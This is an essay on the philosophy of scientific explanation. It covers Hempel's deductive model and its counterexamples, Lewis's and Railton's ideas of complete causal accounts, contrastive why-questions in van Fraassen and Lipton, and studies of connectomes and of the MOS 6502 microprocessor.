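# What makes an explanation adequate: complete causal accounts, partial accounts and false models

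## What explanations are and how they can be incomplete or false

A scientific explanation is an account of why something happens, whether a single event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, or a regularity, such as the way light bends when it enters water. Philosophers have asked since antiquity what such an account must contain, and the modern debate dates from the 1940s. The question is hard because good explanations leave out most of the causes of what they explain, and many rest on assumptions that their users know to be false.

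In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik asks why the coffee on her desk is at 70°F, and answers that her office is at 70°F and the coffee has sat there for hours. A longer answer is that the cup held eight ounces at 170°F when she put it down four hours ago, and that evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation together removed heat fast enough, given the masses and heat capacities involved, to cool the coffee to 70°F well within the four hours. Both answers are true, and the longer one includes far more of the causes, but Potochnik holds that the shorter one is at least sometimes the better explanation.

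Her reason concerns scope. The short answer tells a listener what the temperature depends on and how widely that dependence holds. In a 65°F office the coffee would have ended at 65°F, and cold tea would have ended at 70°F just as the coffee did. The long answer does not indicate which of its details could have been different without changing the result. The starting temperature, for example, makes little difference after four hours. Suppose that the gap between drink and room halves every thirty minutes (a figure chosen only for illustration). After four hours it has halved eight times and is 1/256 of its original size. Coffee that began 100 degrees above the room ends 0.4 degrees above it, and iced tea that began 30 degrees below ends 0.1 degrees below. The starting temperature would matter much more if the question were why the coffee was at about 110°F after forty minutes, and Potochnik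 does not claim that tracing the process is never right. She thinks it may be the only explanation possible when an outcome depends delicately on a great many factors.

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* (here the coffee's temperature) and what explains it the *explanans* (here the room's temperature and the hours of standing). A *cause* is anything that helps bring about the explanandum. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse causation further, but one influential test, from James Woodward, is whether intervening on the supposed cause would change the effect. A *model* is a simplified system, described in equations, a program or words, that scientists use to study a real one.

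There are two ways to simplify an explanation. *Abstraction* leaves out a detail without saying anything false about it, as the short answer does with the 170°F, and so makes the account incomplete. *Idealisation* assumes something false to make the problem easier, and so makes the account partly false. The sum above contains at least two idealisations. One is that the room stays at exactly 70°F, though the coffee must warm it very slightly. Another is that the gap halves at a steady pace, though evaporation from an open cup does not follow that pattern.

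### Explanation as deduction

The theory that set the terms of the modern debate treats an explanation as an argument. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The column drops for a moment and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the level falls; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the level climbs. Some of the statements in this account give particular conditions (the tube is glass, it is partly full of mercury, it is in hot water). The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Given both, the drop and the rise follow logically. With $C$ for conditions, $L$ for laws and $E$ for the explanandum, the pattern is

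$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

where the sign $\vdash$ means that what stands on its right follows from what stands on its left. This is the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, law. Hempel and Oppenheim required four things of an explanation: that $E$ follow from the explanans, that the explanans include general laws which the derivation really needs, that experiment or observation could in principle test it, and that it be true. They considered asking only for strong evidence in place of truth, and decided against it. On the weaker rule an account could be a correct explanation for some years and then cease to be one when contrary evidence arrived, whereas we would ordinarily say that it had never been correct.

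The model also gives "incomplete" a definite meaning. An explanation is incomplete if it omits laws or conditions needed to predict the event. If someone says that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, because the explanation includes no laws and too few conditions. Sometimes the missing parts are easy to supply, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put in hot tea. In other cases, such as tracing the oddities of an artist's work to a neurosis, nobody knows how to supply them, and Hempel and Oppenheim accept the explanation only as a pointer to further research.

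Michael Scriven, one of the model's early critics, thought this was the wrong way to look at everyday explanations. Suppose someone says that a car's radiator burst because the car stood outside all night without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. According to Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of a history of the debate by one of its main participants, Scriven found that explanation satisfactory as it stands. If somebody challenges it, one can cite the law that water expands on freezing, but Scriven held that the law then justifies the explanation rather than completing it. Hempel agreed that speakers may omit an obvious law but insisted that the correct explanation, stated in full, contains one, so they could agree on every fact about the radiator and still disagree about whether the short explanation was complete.

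### Why deduction is not enough

Some arguments meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions but explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the two best-known cases. In one, a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$ when the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon. If the pole is ten metres tall and the angle is 30 degrees, the shadow is 17.3 metres long. This derivation relies on the law that light travels in straight lines, and it seems a good explanation of the shadow's length. But the same law and angle also yield $h = s\tan\theta$, so one can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length just as soundly. Nobody would ordinarily say that the pole is ten metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

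In the other case, a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No male who does so gets pregnant, so Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true, the generalisation has no exceptions, and the derivation uses it. But the pills are irrelevant, because the probability of pregnancy among males is zero with or without them. Including this irrelevant fact leaves the argument valid but stops it from explaining why Jones does not get pregnant.

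The obvious problem with both arguments is that they miss the causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the pills do nothing to keep Jones from becoming pregnant. Hempel could not solve this by adding a causal requirement to his model, because he held that causal claims are only claims about regularities, and both examples already contain regularities. Wesley Salmon, who devised the pill example, first proposed that a factor explains an outcome only if it changes the outcome's probability. This rules out the pills but does not settle the direction of causation. If A causes B and B causes C, the probabilities can show the same pattern of dependence as when B causes both A and C. Salmon later used physical processes and their interactions to account for causation, and Woodward used interventions.

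Most philosophers of explanation now work within some causal account, and the coffee is a borderline case. Elliott Sober argues that equilibrium explanations are not causal because they do not trace how the system reached its current state. Defenders of a broader notion of causal explanation reply that the coffee passes Woodward's test, since changing the room's temperature would change the coffee's.

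### Prediction, description and understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ only in whether we already know that $E$ has happened. Causation also undermines this symmetry. A sharp fall in the barometer helps us predict a storm but is not part of why the storm happens. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) gives a case from neuroscience in which two nerve cells receive signals from a third but do not affect each other. A researcher can build a model that accurately predicts one cell's activity from the other's, but the model does not explain that activity.

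An accurate description can also fail to explain. A field guide may describe a bird's plumage correctly without giving any reason for it. Craver makes a similar point about Snell's law, the formula for how far light bends when it passes from one medium to another. The law covers every case of bending but doesn't explain why light bends at all. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon asked what Laplace's demon, a being that knows all the laws and the entire state of the world at one moment and can calculate the rest, would still lack if it had no explanations. He later called this a particularly inept way to put the question, because a being with no gaps in its knowledge would have no occasion to ask why. But he kept the gist of his answer, that explaining requires knowledge of what causes what as well as knowledge of what happens when. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, denies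 that there is any special explanatory knowledge. On his theory, an explanation is ordinary descriptive information that answers a why-question in the context where somebody asks it.

Understanding differs from explanation because it belongs to a person. If someone can say how a phenomenon would have differed under other conditions, that is a reasonable sign that she understands it. The feeling of understanding is a much less reliable sign. Hempel remarked that people have found appeals to fate and hidden powers satisfying, and Craver imagines a lecturer who teaches a class that black holes inside the cell produce nerve impulses. The students may follow the lecture and feel satisfied, but they have only the illusion of understanding.

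However, it would be hasty to separate explanation from understanding entirely. An older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, makes this objection to Hempel's treatment of everyday cases. If the radiator story is explanatory because of a deductive argument in the background, but neither speaker nor listener knows that argument, it is hard to see how it could help either of them understand. The objection seems right, and it counts against any theory on which a short explanation's merit depends entirely on a long one that nobody has in mind.

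### Explanations in the world and explanations on paper

The word "explanation" is ambiguous. Craver compares several sentences about the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In one, a lecturer named Jon explains the action potential to his class. In the others, what explains it is the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane, the Hodgkin-Huxley model (a set of equations for the membrane's voltage) or, more awkwardly, Jon's mental picture of the process. Each sentence makes sense by itself, but it would be odd to say that Jon and the ions explain the action potential together. The ions explain it in the *ontic* sense, because they produce the pulse and would do so even if nobody had ever studied nerves. The lecture, the equations and the mental picture are explanations in the *epistemic* sense, as representations or acts of communication.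 Salmon, who did much to establish the two terms, used "epistemic" more narrowly, chiefly for views like Hempel's that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected.

The meaning of "complete" depends on the sense of "explanation". An ontic explanation consists of all and only the relevant factors themselves, whatever they are, so only a representation can leave something out or get something wrong. A representation is complete if it records everything relevant, as the philosopher Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text" would. Actual explanations give pieces of that full account.

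Craver wants philosophy to start from the ontic sense of explanation, because how good Jon's lecture is depends on what actually happens in the membrane. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen hold instead that explaining is a cognitive activity that uses representations of mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. *The Epistemic and Ontic Conceptions of Scientific Explanation* (2017) argues that Hempel and Railton, whom Salmon had presented as rivals, were answering different questions.

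Craver is surely right that whether an explanation has its causes right depends on the world. But both accounts of the coffee have them right, and the physics of heat alone gives no reason to prefer the shorter one. Craver could reply that the starting temperature was never relevant to the coffee being 70°F, and so was never part of the ontic explanation. That may well be so, but the reply relies on a standard of relevance, and the two accounts raise the very question of what that standard should be.

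Falsehood raises a similar problem. Physiologists who model the action potential may assume that the nerve fibre is a perfect cylinder and that the current through its membrane is exactly proportional to the voltage, as Ohm's law states. Craver holds that such a model does not truly represent the explanation but still conveys true information about it, because the false assumptions bring out features that would otherwise be hard to see. This defence does not apply to the lecturer's black holes.

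Anyone explaining something therefore has to ask how much the explanation may leave out and how much of it may be false. The short answer about the coffee succeeds even though it omits nearly every cause. Potochnik also imagines a smoker, Laura, who carries a gene variant that affects how people respond to social stress and can lead them to take up smoking. Saying that she started because of the variant cites a genuine cause but plainly fails as an explanation. Falsehoods differ in a similar way, since a perfectly cylindrical nerve fibre is acceptable but a black hole is not.

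## Whether a complete causal account is possible or useful

David Lewis and Peter Railton each described what a complete explanation would contain, and on both accounts it would be far too large for anyone to state. Three claims are easily confused here: that a complete causal account of an event exists, that people could obtain it, and that having it would explain the event. Each needs its own argument, and someone can accept that complete accounts exist while doubting that they would be useful.

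### Causal histories and the ideal explanatory text

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Without any one of these, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Each of them also had causes, which are causes of the crash too, and so on back, perhaps for ever. Lewis thinks such causal histories are at least enormous and may be infinite.

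Causal chains can split and rejoin, so the causes don't form a neat tree. Whatever in the driver's childhood made him reckless lies behind both his drinking and the state of his tyre. The chains are also dense, meaning that there are always further causes between a cause and its effect. The corner and the oncoming car made him swerve. The swerve, the ice and the tyre produced a skid, and because he was drunk he braked, which made the skid worse. This account covers only the last second before the impact, and it leaves out most of that second because the process was continuous. One could trace a chain back to its beginning and still omit nearly all of it. There is also no single right way to count the causes. The tyre's baldness consists of the baldness of its inner and outer halves, so it can be listed as one cause or two.

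Lewis calls the whole structure the *causal history* of the crash. It contains the crash, everything on which the crash depends, everything on which those things depend in turn, and nothing else. It includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. If one person says "the cause" was the tyre and another says it was the drink, Lewis thinks they agree about the history and differ only over which part matters for their purposes.

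He argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The information need not name a cause. If a CIA man was in the room when an official dropped dead, and we are told that the agent was there by pure coincidence, we learn that the recent causal history contains no plot. Even the claim that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a stock example of an empty explanation, gives some information. It rules out the possibility that opium merchants sell an inert powder and secretly slip the patient a real sleeping drug.

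Some explanations of events do not look causal. A collapsing star stops collapsing because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a rule of quantum physics about which states particles can occupy together. The star has no further state to enter, so it stops without anything pushing back against the collapse. Lewis replies that this too is information about a causal history, namely that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. The reply saves the thesis, but a star that stopped for no reason would fit the same negative description, and citing the exclusion principle surely gives us more information than that.

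Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, reached a similar view starting from Hempel's model, which requires explanations to include laws. But people explain the clicking of a Geiger counter by saying that the rock beside it contains uranium, without mentioning any law. Railton therefore kept the laws but moved them into the ideal explanatory text. For the outcome of a causal process, this text would cover every link in the network of causes that led to it. It would include the laws governing each link, derive those laws from theory, and describe the mechanisms in full detail at every level of analysis. An actual statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what this text contains.

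Explanations therefore lie on a continuum. Saying that a muon, a short-lived particle, decayed because it was unstable tells us a little, since it rules out bombardment by other particles. Saying that a lobster is blue because of a very rare random mutation tells us somewhat more, because it identifies the process as genetic and gives a rough idea of the probability. A physics textbook's treatment of radioactive decay tells us far more. Railton refused to draw a line on this continuum between explaining and failing to explain.

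### Whether a complete account exists

Lewis argues that a complete causal account exists. Of the many true propositions about the causal history of the crash, one is the strongest because it includes everything the others state. Lewis calls it the whole explanation. It exists whether or not anybody knows it, and he allows that it might have no finite expression in any language we could use.

Hempel thought the notion of a complete explanation often makes no sense. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he considers the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. A complete explanation would have to account for the temperature and pressure of the lava at every point, what happened to every person and animal, and the fact that a museum in Naples now displays certain victims' remains. It would also have to account for the books written about the eruption, since Hempel saw no clear way to exclude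 any fact as irrelevant to the event. He had already called this sort of completeness "self-defeating" in *Two Models of Scientific Explanation* (1962), because an event has infinitely many aspects and no finite set of statements can account for them all.

Hempel's alternative was to explain facts that a sentence can state, such as that the eruption lasted a certain number of hours. Whether an explanation is complete then depends on the sentence. Suppose someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, and the heat alone would lengthen it by 0.5 mm and the stretching alone by 0.3 mm (illustrative figures). Hempel holds that the heating completely explains why the rod got longer, even though the stretching also contributed. Explaining why it grew by 0.8 mm requires both causes and the laws for their joint effect.

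Hempel's argument about Vesuvius does not refute Railton, because Railton's ideal text also explains a stated fact about an event, not every aspect of the event. Another of Hempel's arguments comes closer. If an explanation were complete only when it also explained every fact and law it used, we would need explanations of those explanations, and so on without end. Hempel thought that anyone who wanted this had misunderstood what explanation is. Railton's text does keep tracing causes back, and he accepts that it would be infinite if time had no beginning or were infinitely divisible. If time is continuous, the text might even have more parts than there are whole numbers, so that not even an endless list could contain them.

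Hempel showed that nobody could state an infinite account, but infinite things can exist, so his point doesn't refute Lewis's argument. Railton also thinks that the regress can stop. He knew of no reason in physics why there is negative electric charge but no negative gravity, and if this is a basic fact about the universe, the ideal text contains no further explanation of it.

Chance also limits what a complete account can explain. In one of Railton's examples, a gardener sprays healthy milkweed with a weedkiller that cuts each plant's probability of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05. One plant survives. The explanation is that after the spraying it had a 0.05 probability of surviving and, by chance, it did. Someone may still ask why this plant survived rather than died, but if the process really was a matter of chance, even the complete text contains no answer. A complete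 account therefore only has to answer the why-questions that have answers, so the claim that one exists is easier to defend but less impressive.

### Whether anyone could obtain one

Railton agreed that nobody will ever write down an ideal text, and he did not think scientists were trying to. He wrote that the ideal is "to have the ability (in principle) to produce arbitrary parts of" such texts. Scientists divide the work. A chemist may not care where her reagents came from, but a cosmologist studies how such substances formed and a geologist studies how they spread over the earth's surface. On this view, our understanding of a phenomenon is incomplete if we could not, even in principle, fill in some link in its history.

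Hempel defended his own models in much the same way, by comparing them to the logician's concept of proof. Mathematicians skip steps, so their proofs rarely meet the formal standard, but the standard helps us tell harmless gaps from serious ones. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, note that Salmon wanted something similar from Railton's ideal text. He thought it could show which factors are objectively relevant, and that a theory of explanation based entirely on who is asking and in what context could not.

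The comparison with proofs is only partly convincing. A mathematician who suspects a gap in a proof can write out the missing steps and check them, but nobody has the ideal text to compare an explanation with. Railton concedes that we will often be unable to tell how much information about the text an explanation carries. He also had no general theory of this kind of information. By his definition, "the relevant ideal text contains more than a hundred words" is a very weak explanation of a radioactive decay, a result he tolerates. So the ideal makes clear what it means to call an explanation partial, but it is not much help in measuring how partial the explanation is.

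Most people do not judge completeness by the amount of causal history. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani asked volunteers to rate explanations of invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Every explanation in their second experiment contained two causal claims, but the ratings varied with how the claims were connected. Chains, in which A causes B and B causes C, averaged 3.26. Explanations in which A and B each cause C averaged 2.83, and those in which A causes both B and C averaged 2.64. Lewis's crash, with its five converging causes, has the same structure as the explanations that averaged 2.83.

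Small nervous systems offer a more practical test of whether a complete account is possible, because biologists have set out to map every neuron in them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of their connections, called a *connectome*, since 1986. But Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, point out that we can know the connections without knowing what each neuron does with its inputs. That depends on which chemicals the neuron releases, which ion channels it has and how each of its synapses responds to voltage. Current methods of mapping connections do not capture all of this.

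The worm's wiring diagram is accurate, but it omits a whole class of causes that affect how signals travel. Randi, Sharma, Dvali and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time while they recorded activity across the worm's head. They measured more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, and signals often travelled differently from what models based on the wiring predicted. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons that aren't wired together.

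The fruit fly is a more encouraging case, although its brain is several hundred times larger. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation based on this wiring, in which every neuron is the same simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. With its sugar-detecting neurons activated, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that a real fly uses to start feeding. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes a model in which the properties of individual neurons were adjusted until it could detect movement. Its activity then matched many earlier recordings from flies.

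Both models combined the wiring with either a guess about how neurons behave or an assumption about what the circuit is for. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined how far the wiring alone determines what a network does. They found that artificial networks with identical connections could differ widely in activity if their units had different properties. Recordings from a small subset of the units were often enough to remove the ambiguity. This is roughly what Railton's version of the ideal would lead one to expect. Researchers can obtain the account in parts, and how much of it they need depends on what they want to explain. The wiring and a crude model of the neuron help a great deal in identifying the feeding circuit, but much less in predicting the activity of every cell.

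### Whether having one would explain

Lewis suggests that understanding why an event happened might simply mean having information about its causal history, so that having more information means understanding it better. He thinks that, other things being equal, an explanation improves as it includes more correct information, up to the unattainable limit of the whole explanation.

Lewis lists ways in which an act of explaining can go wrong even if everything in it is true. The listener may already know it, may care about a different part of the causal history, or may receive more than she can handle "in a disorganized jumble". But Lewis regards these as faults that can affect any communication about something large and complicated, and says they would apply equally to a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network. On this view, a complete account would contain everything anyone could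 want, provided they had the time and patience to find their way around it.

One of Railton's own examples raises a doubt about this. In classical physics, the ideal text for why a gas is in a certain state is the history of all its molecules. Physicists instead explain the gas's behaviour by showing that, from all but a few of the possible starting arrangements, the gas will over a long enough period spend most of its time at or near equilibrium. Railton counts this as information about the ideal text because it describes a feature of the causal process, its insensitivity to where the molecules began. As with the coffee, this insensitivity is the interesting fact, but somebody who read only the history of this gas would find one long series of collisions and learn nothing about other starting arrangements. She could work out their results from the laws, which the text includes, but she would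 have to think of doing so.

Jonas and Kording tested this question on a system with a complete causal record, the MOS 6502. This 1970s microprocessor powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, at about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second, and analysed the data as neuroscientists analyse recordings from brains.

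A chip is a useful test case because engineers already know how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals control the registers (small stores that hold one number each) and a unit that does arithmetic. Then it fetches the next instruction. A successful analysis should lead towards a description like this.

They first analysed the chip's wiring, using an algorithm they had introduced in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), which groups transistors by their patterns of connection. In the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, the algorithm separated transistors that store information, transistors that mostly act as inverters (turning 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s), and transistors that link the registers to a shared data line. In 2014 they had counted this as a success because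 computer architects would recognise the groups. By 2017 they called it superficially impressive. The chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups are far from showing how the chip works.

Next they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group do general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none specialises in any game, though a careless researcher might conclude that she had found the Donkey Kong transistor. Brown (2014) had anticipated this problem with a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred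 computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that those with no picture share damage to the video card. She learns that a computer needs the card to produce a picture, but still has little idea how the computer works.

Recordings from the transistors looked much like data from a brain. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, yet the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had no direct role in setting that brightness. Although pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, a group of 64 was far from independent. Neuroscientists often take this pattern as a clue to how neurons interact. Activity averaged over small regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

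They also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall*, however, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

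Jonas and Kording had all the transistor-level data one could ask for, and could predict each step perfectly by running the simulation. If understanding meant possessing information, they would have understood the chip before doing any analysis. Lewis could answer that nobody could extract what was wanted from information in that form, a fault already on his list. Railton has a better answer. His ideal text covers every level, so it would describe the registers and adders as well as the transistors, and would explain the chip very well. But this makes the ideal less useful as a guide to research, because the hard part was finding the higher-level description, and more data about transistors would not have supplied it.

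Some researchers have therefore defined understanding so that it requires a short description. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats reverse engineering as faithful summary, so someone who understands a system should be able to compress its description into a few bits while preserving what matters. Storing a simulation of the whole system does not count as understanding it. This definition fits the case of the chip, and a similar difficulty arises with artificial neural networks, whose weights are all recorded.

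There are fair objections to drawing conclusions about brains from a microprocessor. Brains are analogue, noisy and vastly more parallel, a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording grant all this and advise caution, but they reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain. That seems reasonable for noise and size. It is less clear for specialised regions, because some of these methods rely on such divisions and Jonas and Kording admit that they may be stronger in the brain.

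Another objection is that finding a hierarchy may be the wrong test of success for a brain. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* stresses that the answer was known in advance for the processor, whose operations can be drawn as a flow chart. Engineers designed the chip as a hierarchy of modules, so a hierarchical description suits it. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* observes that nobody knows whether a brain has such a description. If it does not, a method that finds no hierarchy in a brain may not have missed anything.

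The study may also have tested the methods without the ideas that would normally guide them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that it lacked a prior theory of which structures do which job. Jonas and Kording largely agree. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them, and they think disabling transistors would have taught them far more if they had also controlled which code the chip was running. They could then have compared a chip that was adding with one that was only moving a number between registers. Knowing that a broken transistor stops *Donkey Kong* is of little use without such a comparison.

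## How the question asked selects the causes that matter

The comparison that Jonas and Kording wanted, between a chip that was adding and one that was only moving a number, has a counterpart in most why-questions. People who ask why something happened usually have in mind something else that could have happened instead, though they seldom mention it. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this with a story about Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. (The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*.)

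In a well-known story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "That's where the money is." The priest presumably wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly. Sutton instead explains why he robs banks rather than, say, candy stores. His answer gives a real cause of his choice, but it doesn't help the priest, because people who never rob anyone also know where the money is.

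A why-question compares what happened with a set of alternatives, called its *contrast class*. Changing the alternatives can change the explanation completely. Sober suggests in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Theories* that if the question is why Willie robbed a bank rather than a bar, the explanation may be that bar owners keep weapons at hand and are willing to use them. If the question is why Willie rather than Sue robbed the bank, the explanation may be that Sue never considered robbing one.

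This also helps explain why people who agree about all the causes of an event can still explain it differently. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India that a peasant attributes to drought and a World Health Organization official attributes to the government's failure to store food. The drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. Both causes belong to what Lewis calls the famine's causal history, but that doesn't settle which to mention.

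### Topic, contrast and relevance

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, built a general theory on observations like these. One of his examples, taken from Norwood Russell Hanson, is a death in a road accident. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that the accident need not have happened if the driver had had a clear view. A mechanic takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes. Van Fraassen concludes that in a certain sense nobody can combine their answers, because each holds fixed what the other varies. This conclusion is too strong if it means that they disagree, since both claims can be true of the same accident. But anyone who wants to say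 what the accident depended on must first decide what to vary and what to hold fixed.

In his theory, a why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the *topic*, the statement whose truth the questioner wants explained. $X$ is the *contrast class*, which contains the topic and its alternatives. $R$ is the *relevance relation*, which fixes what kind of reason the questioner is asking for.

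Suppose that after a short circuit at a power station someone asks, "Why is this conductor warped?" The topic is that this conductor is warped. The alternative might be that it kept its shape, or that some other conductor warped instead. The relevance relation could also vary. An engineer investigating the accident would want the events that led to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch. Someone who already knew about those events might want the standing conditions that allowed them to warp the conductor, such as a strong magnetic field. A visitor who thought the warp was part of the design might ask what function it serves.

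If the engineer wants to know which events caused the conductor to warp rather than keep its shape, a direct answer consists of three claims: the conductor is warped, it did not keep its shape, and moisture condensed in the switch. In general a direct answer has the form

$$P_k \;\wedge\; \neg P_i \text{ for every } i \neq k \;\wedge\; A$$

where $A$ is a statement that bears the relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class. The word "because" only signals that $A$ is the kind of reason that the questioner wanted. Whether it is a good reason is a separate matter.

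On this account, the question of why this conductor warped rather than that one does not arise if both are warped. Other questions arise but have no good answer. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone in his country club has also had untreated syphilis, we cannot explain why he, rather than another member, has paresis.

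Van Fraassen judges a direct answer $A$ by how probable it is given accepted science, how far it favours the topic over its alternatives, and whether some other answer makes it irrelevant. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In his schematic example, ten of a thousand possible outcomes each have a probability of 0.099, the other 990 share the remaining 0.01, and one of the ten occurs. An answer then lowers the probability of that outcome to 0.090 and spreads the other 0.91 evenly over the 999 alternatives. Before the answer, the outcome was as probable as nine of the alternatives, and now it is about 99 times as probable as any of them.

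Van Fraassen illustrates irrelevance with a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to the departments that rejected more people. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, her sex makes no further difference to the probability of her rejection, so her choice of department is a better answer to why she was rejected than her sex. Van Fraassen has no formula for combining these tests and admits that he is less confident in them than in his analysis of questions.

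He also thought the relevance relation could solve the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. If the direction of explanation depends on context, some context should reverse it, and he wrote a short story to provide one. A French nobleman tells a guest that he built a tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A maid tells the guest that the nobleman killed a woman he loved and wanted a tower whose shadow would, at every sunset, cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her version, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower.

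It would be more accurate to say that the nobleman's wish explains the tower's height. He had the wish before he built the tower, while the shadow came afterwards and didn't cause the height. Van Fraassen himself describes the change of context as a shift to another sort of cause, a person's desires. So the story shows that a question can select among causes, but it doesn't show that an effect can explain its cause.

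Van Fraassen's theory also implies that complete information is not enough for an explanation. He imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests, who never thinks of Caesar's death as a stabbing or as an assassination. The being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question but would never ask one, so he concludes that it would have no explanations in our sense. If it did have interests, its questions would depend on context just as ours do.

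### Finding the difference

Lipton offered a more definite test of whether a cause answers a contrastive question, partly in response to Lewis. Lewis held that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. In 1979, for example, Lewis visited Monash University rather than Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains his choice, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. His wish to see friends does not, because he had friends in both places. But if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition without explaining his choice.

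According to Lipton, explaining why P rather than Q requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Monash's invitation to Lewis meets this condition for explaining why he went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a rule for discovering causes. If two cases differ in only one possible cause, and the effect occurs only where that factor is present, we may infer that the factor is a cause.

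Lipton knew that this condition was too simple. Not every absence counts as a missing counterpart. For example, Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis does not help explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton had no general rule for deciding which absences count. He also saw that the condition does not fit a thermometer whose mercury rises rather than falls. The heat clearly made the difference, but there is only one thermometer, so there is no second case in which the heat was missing.

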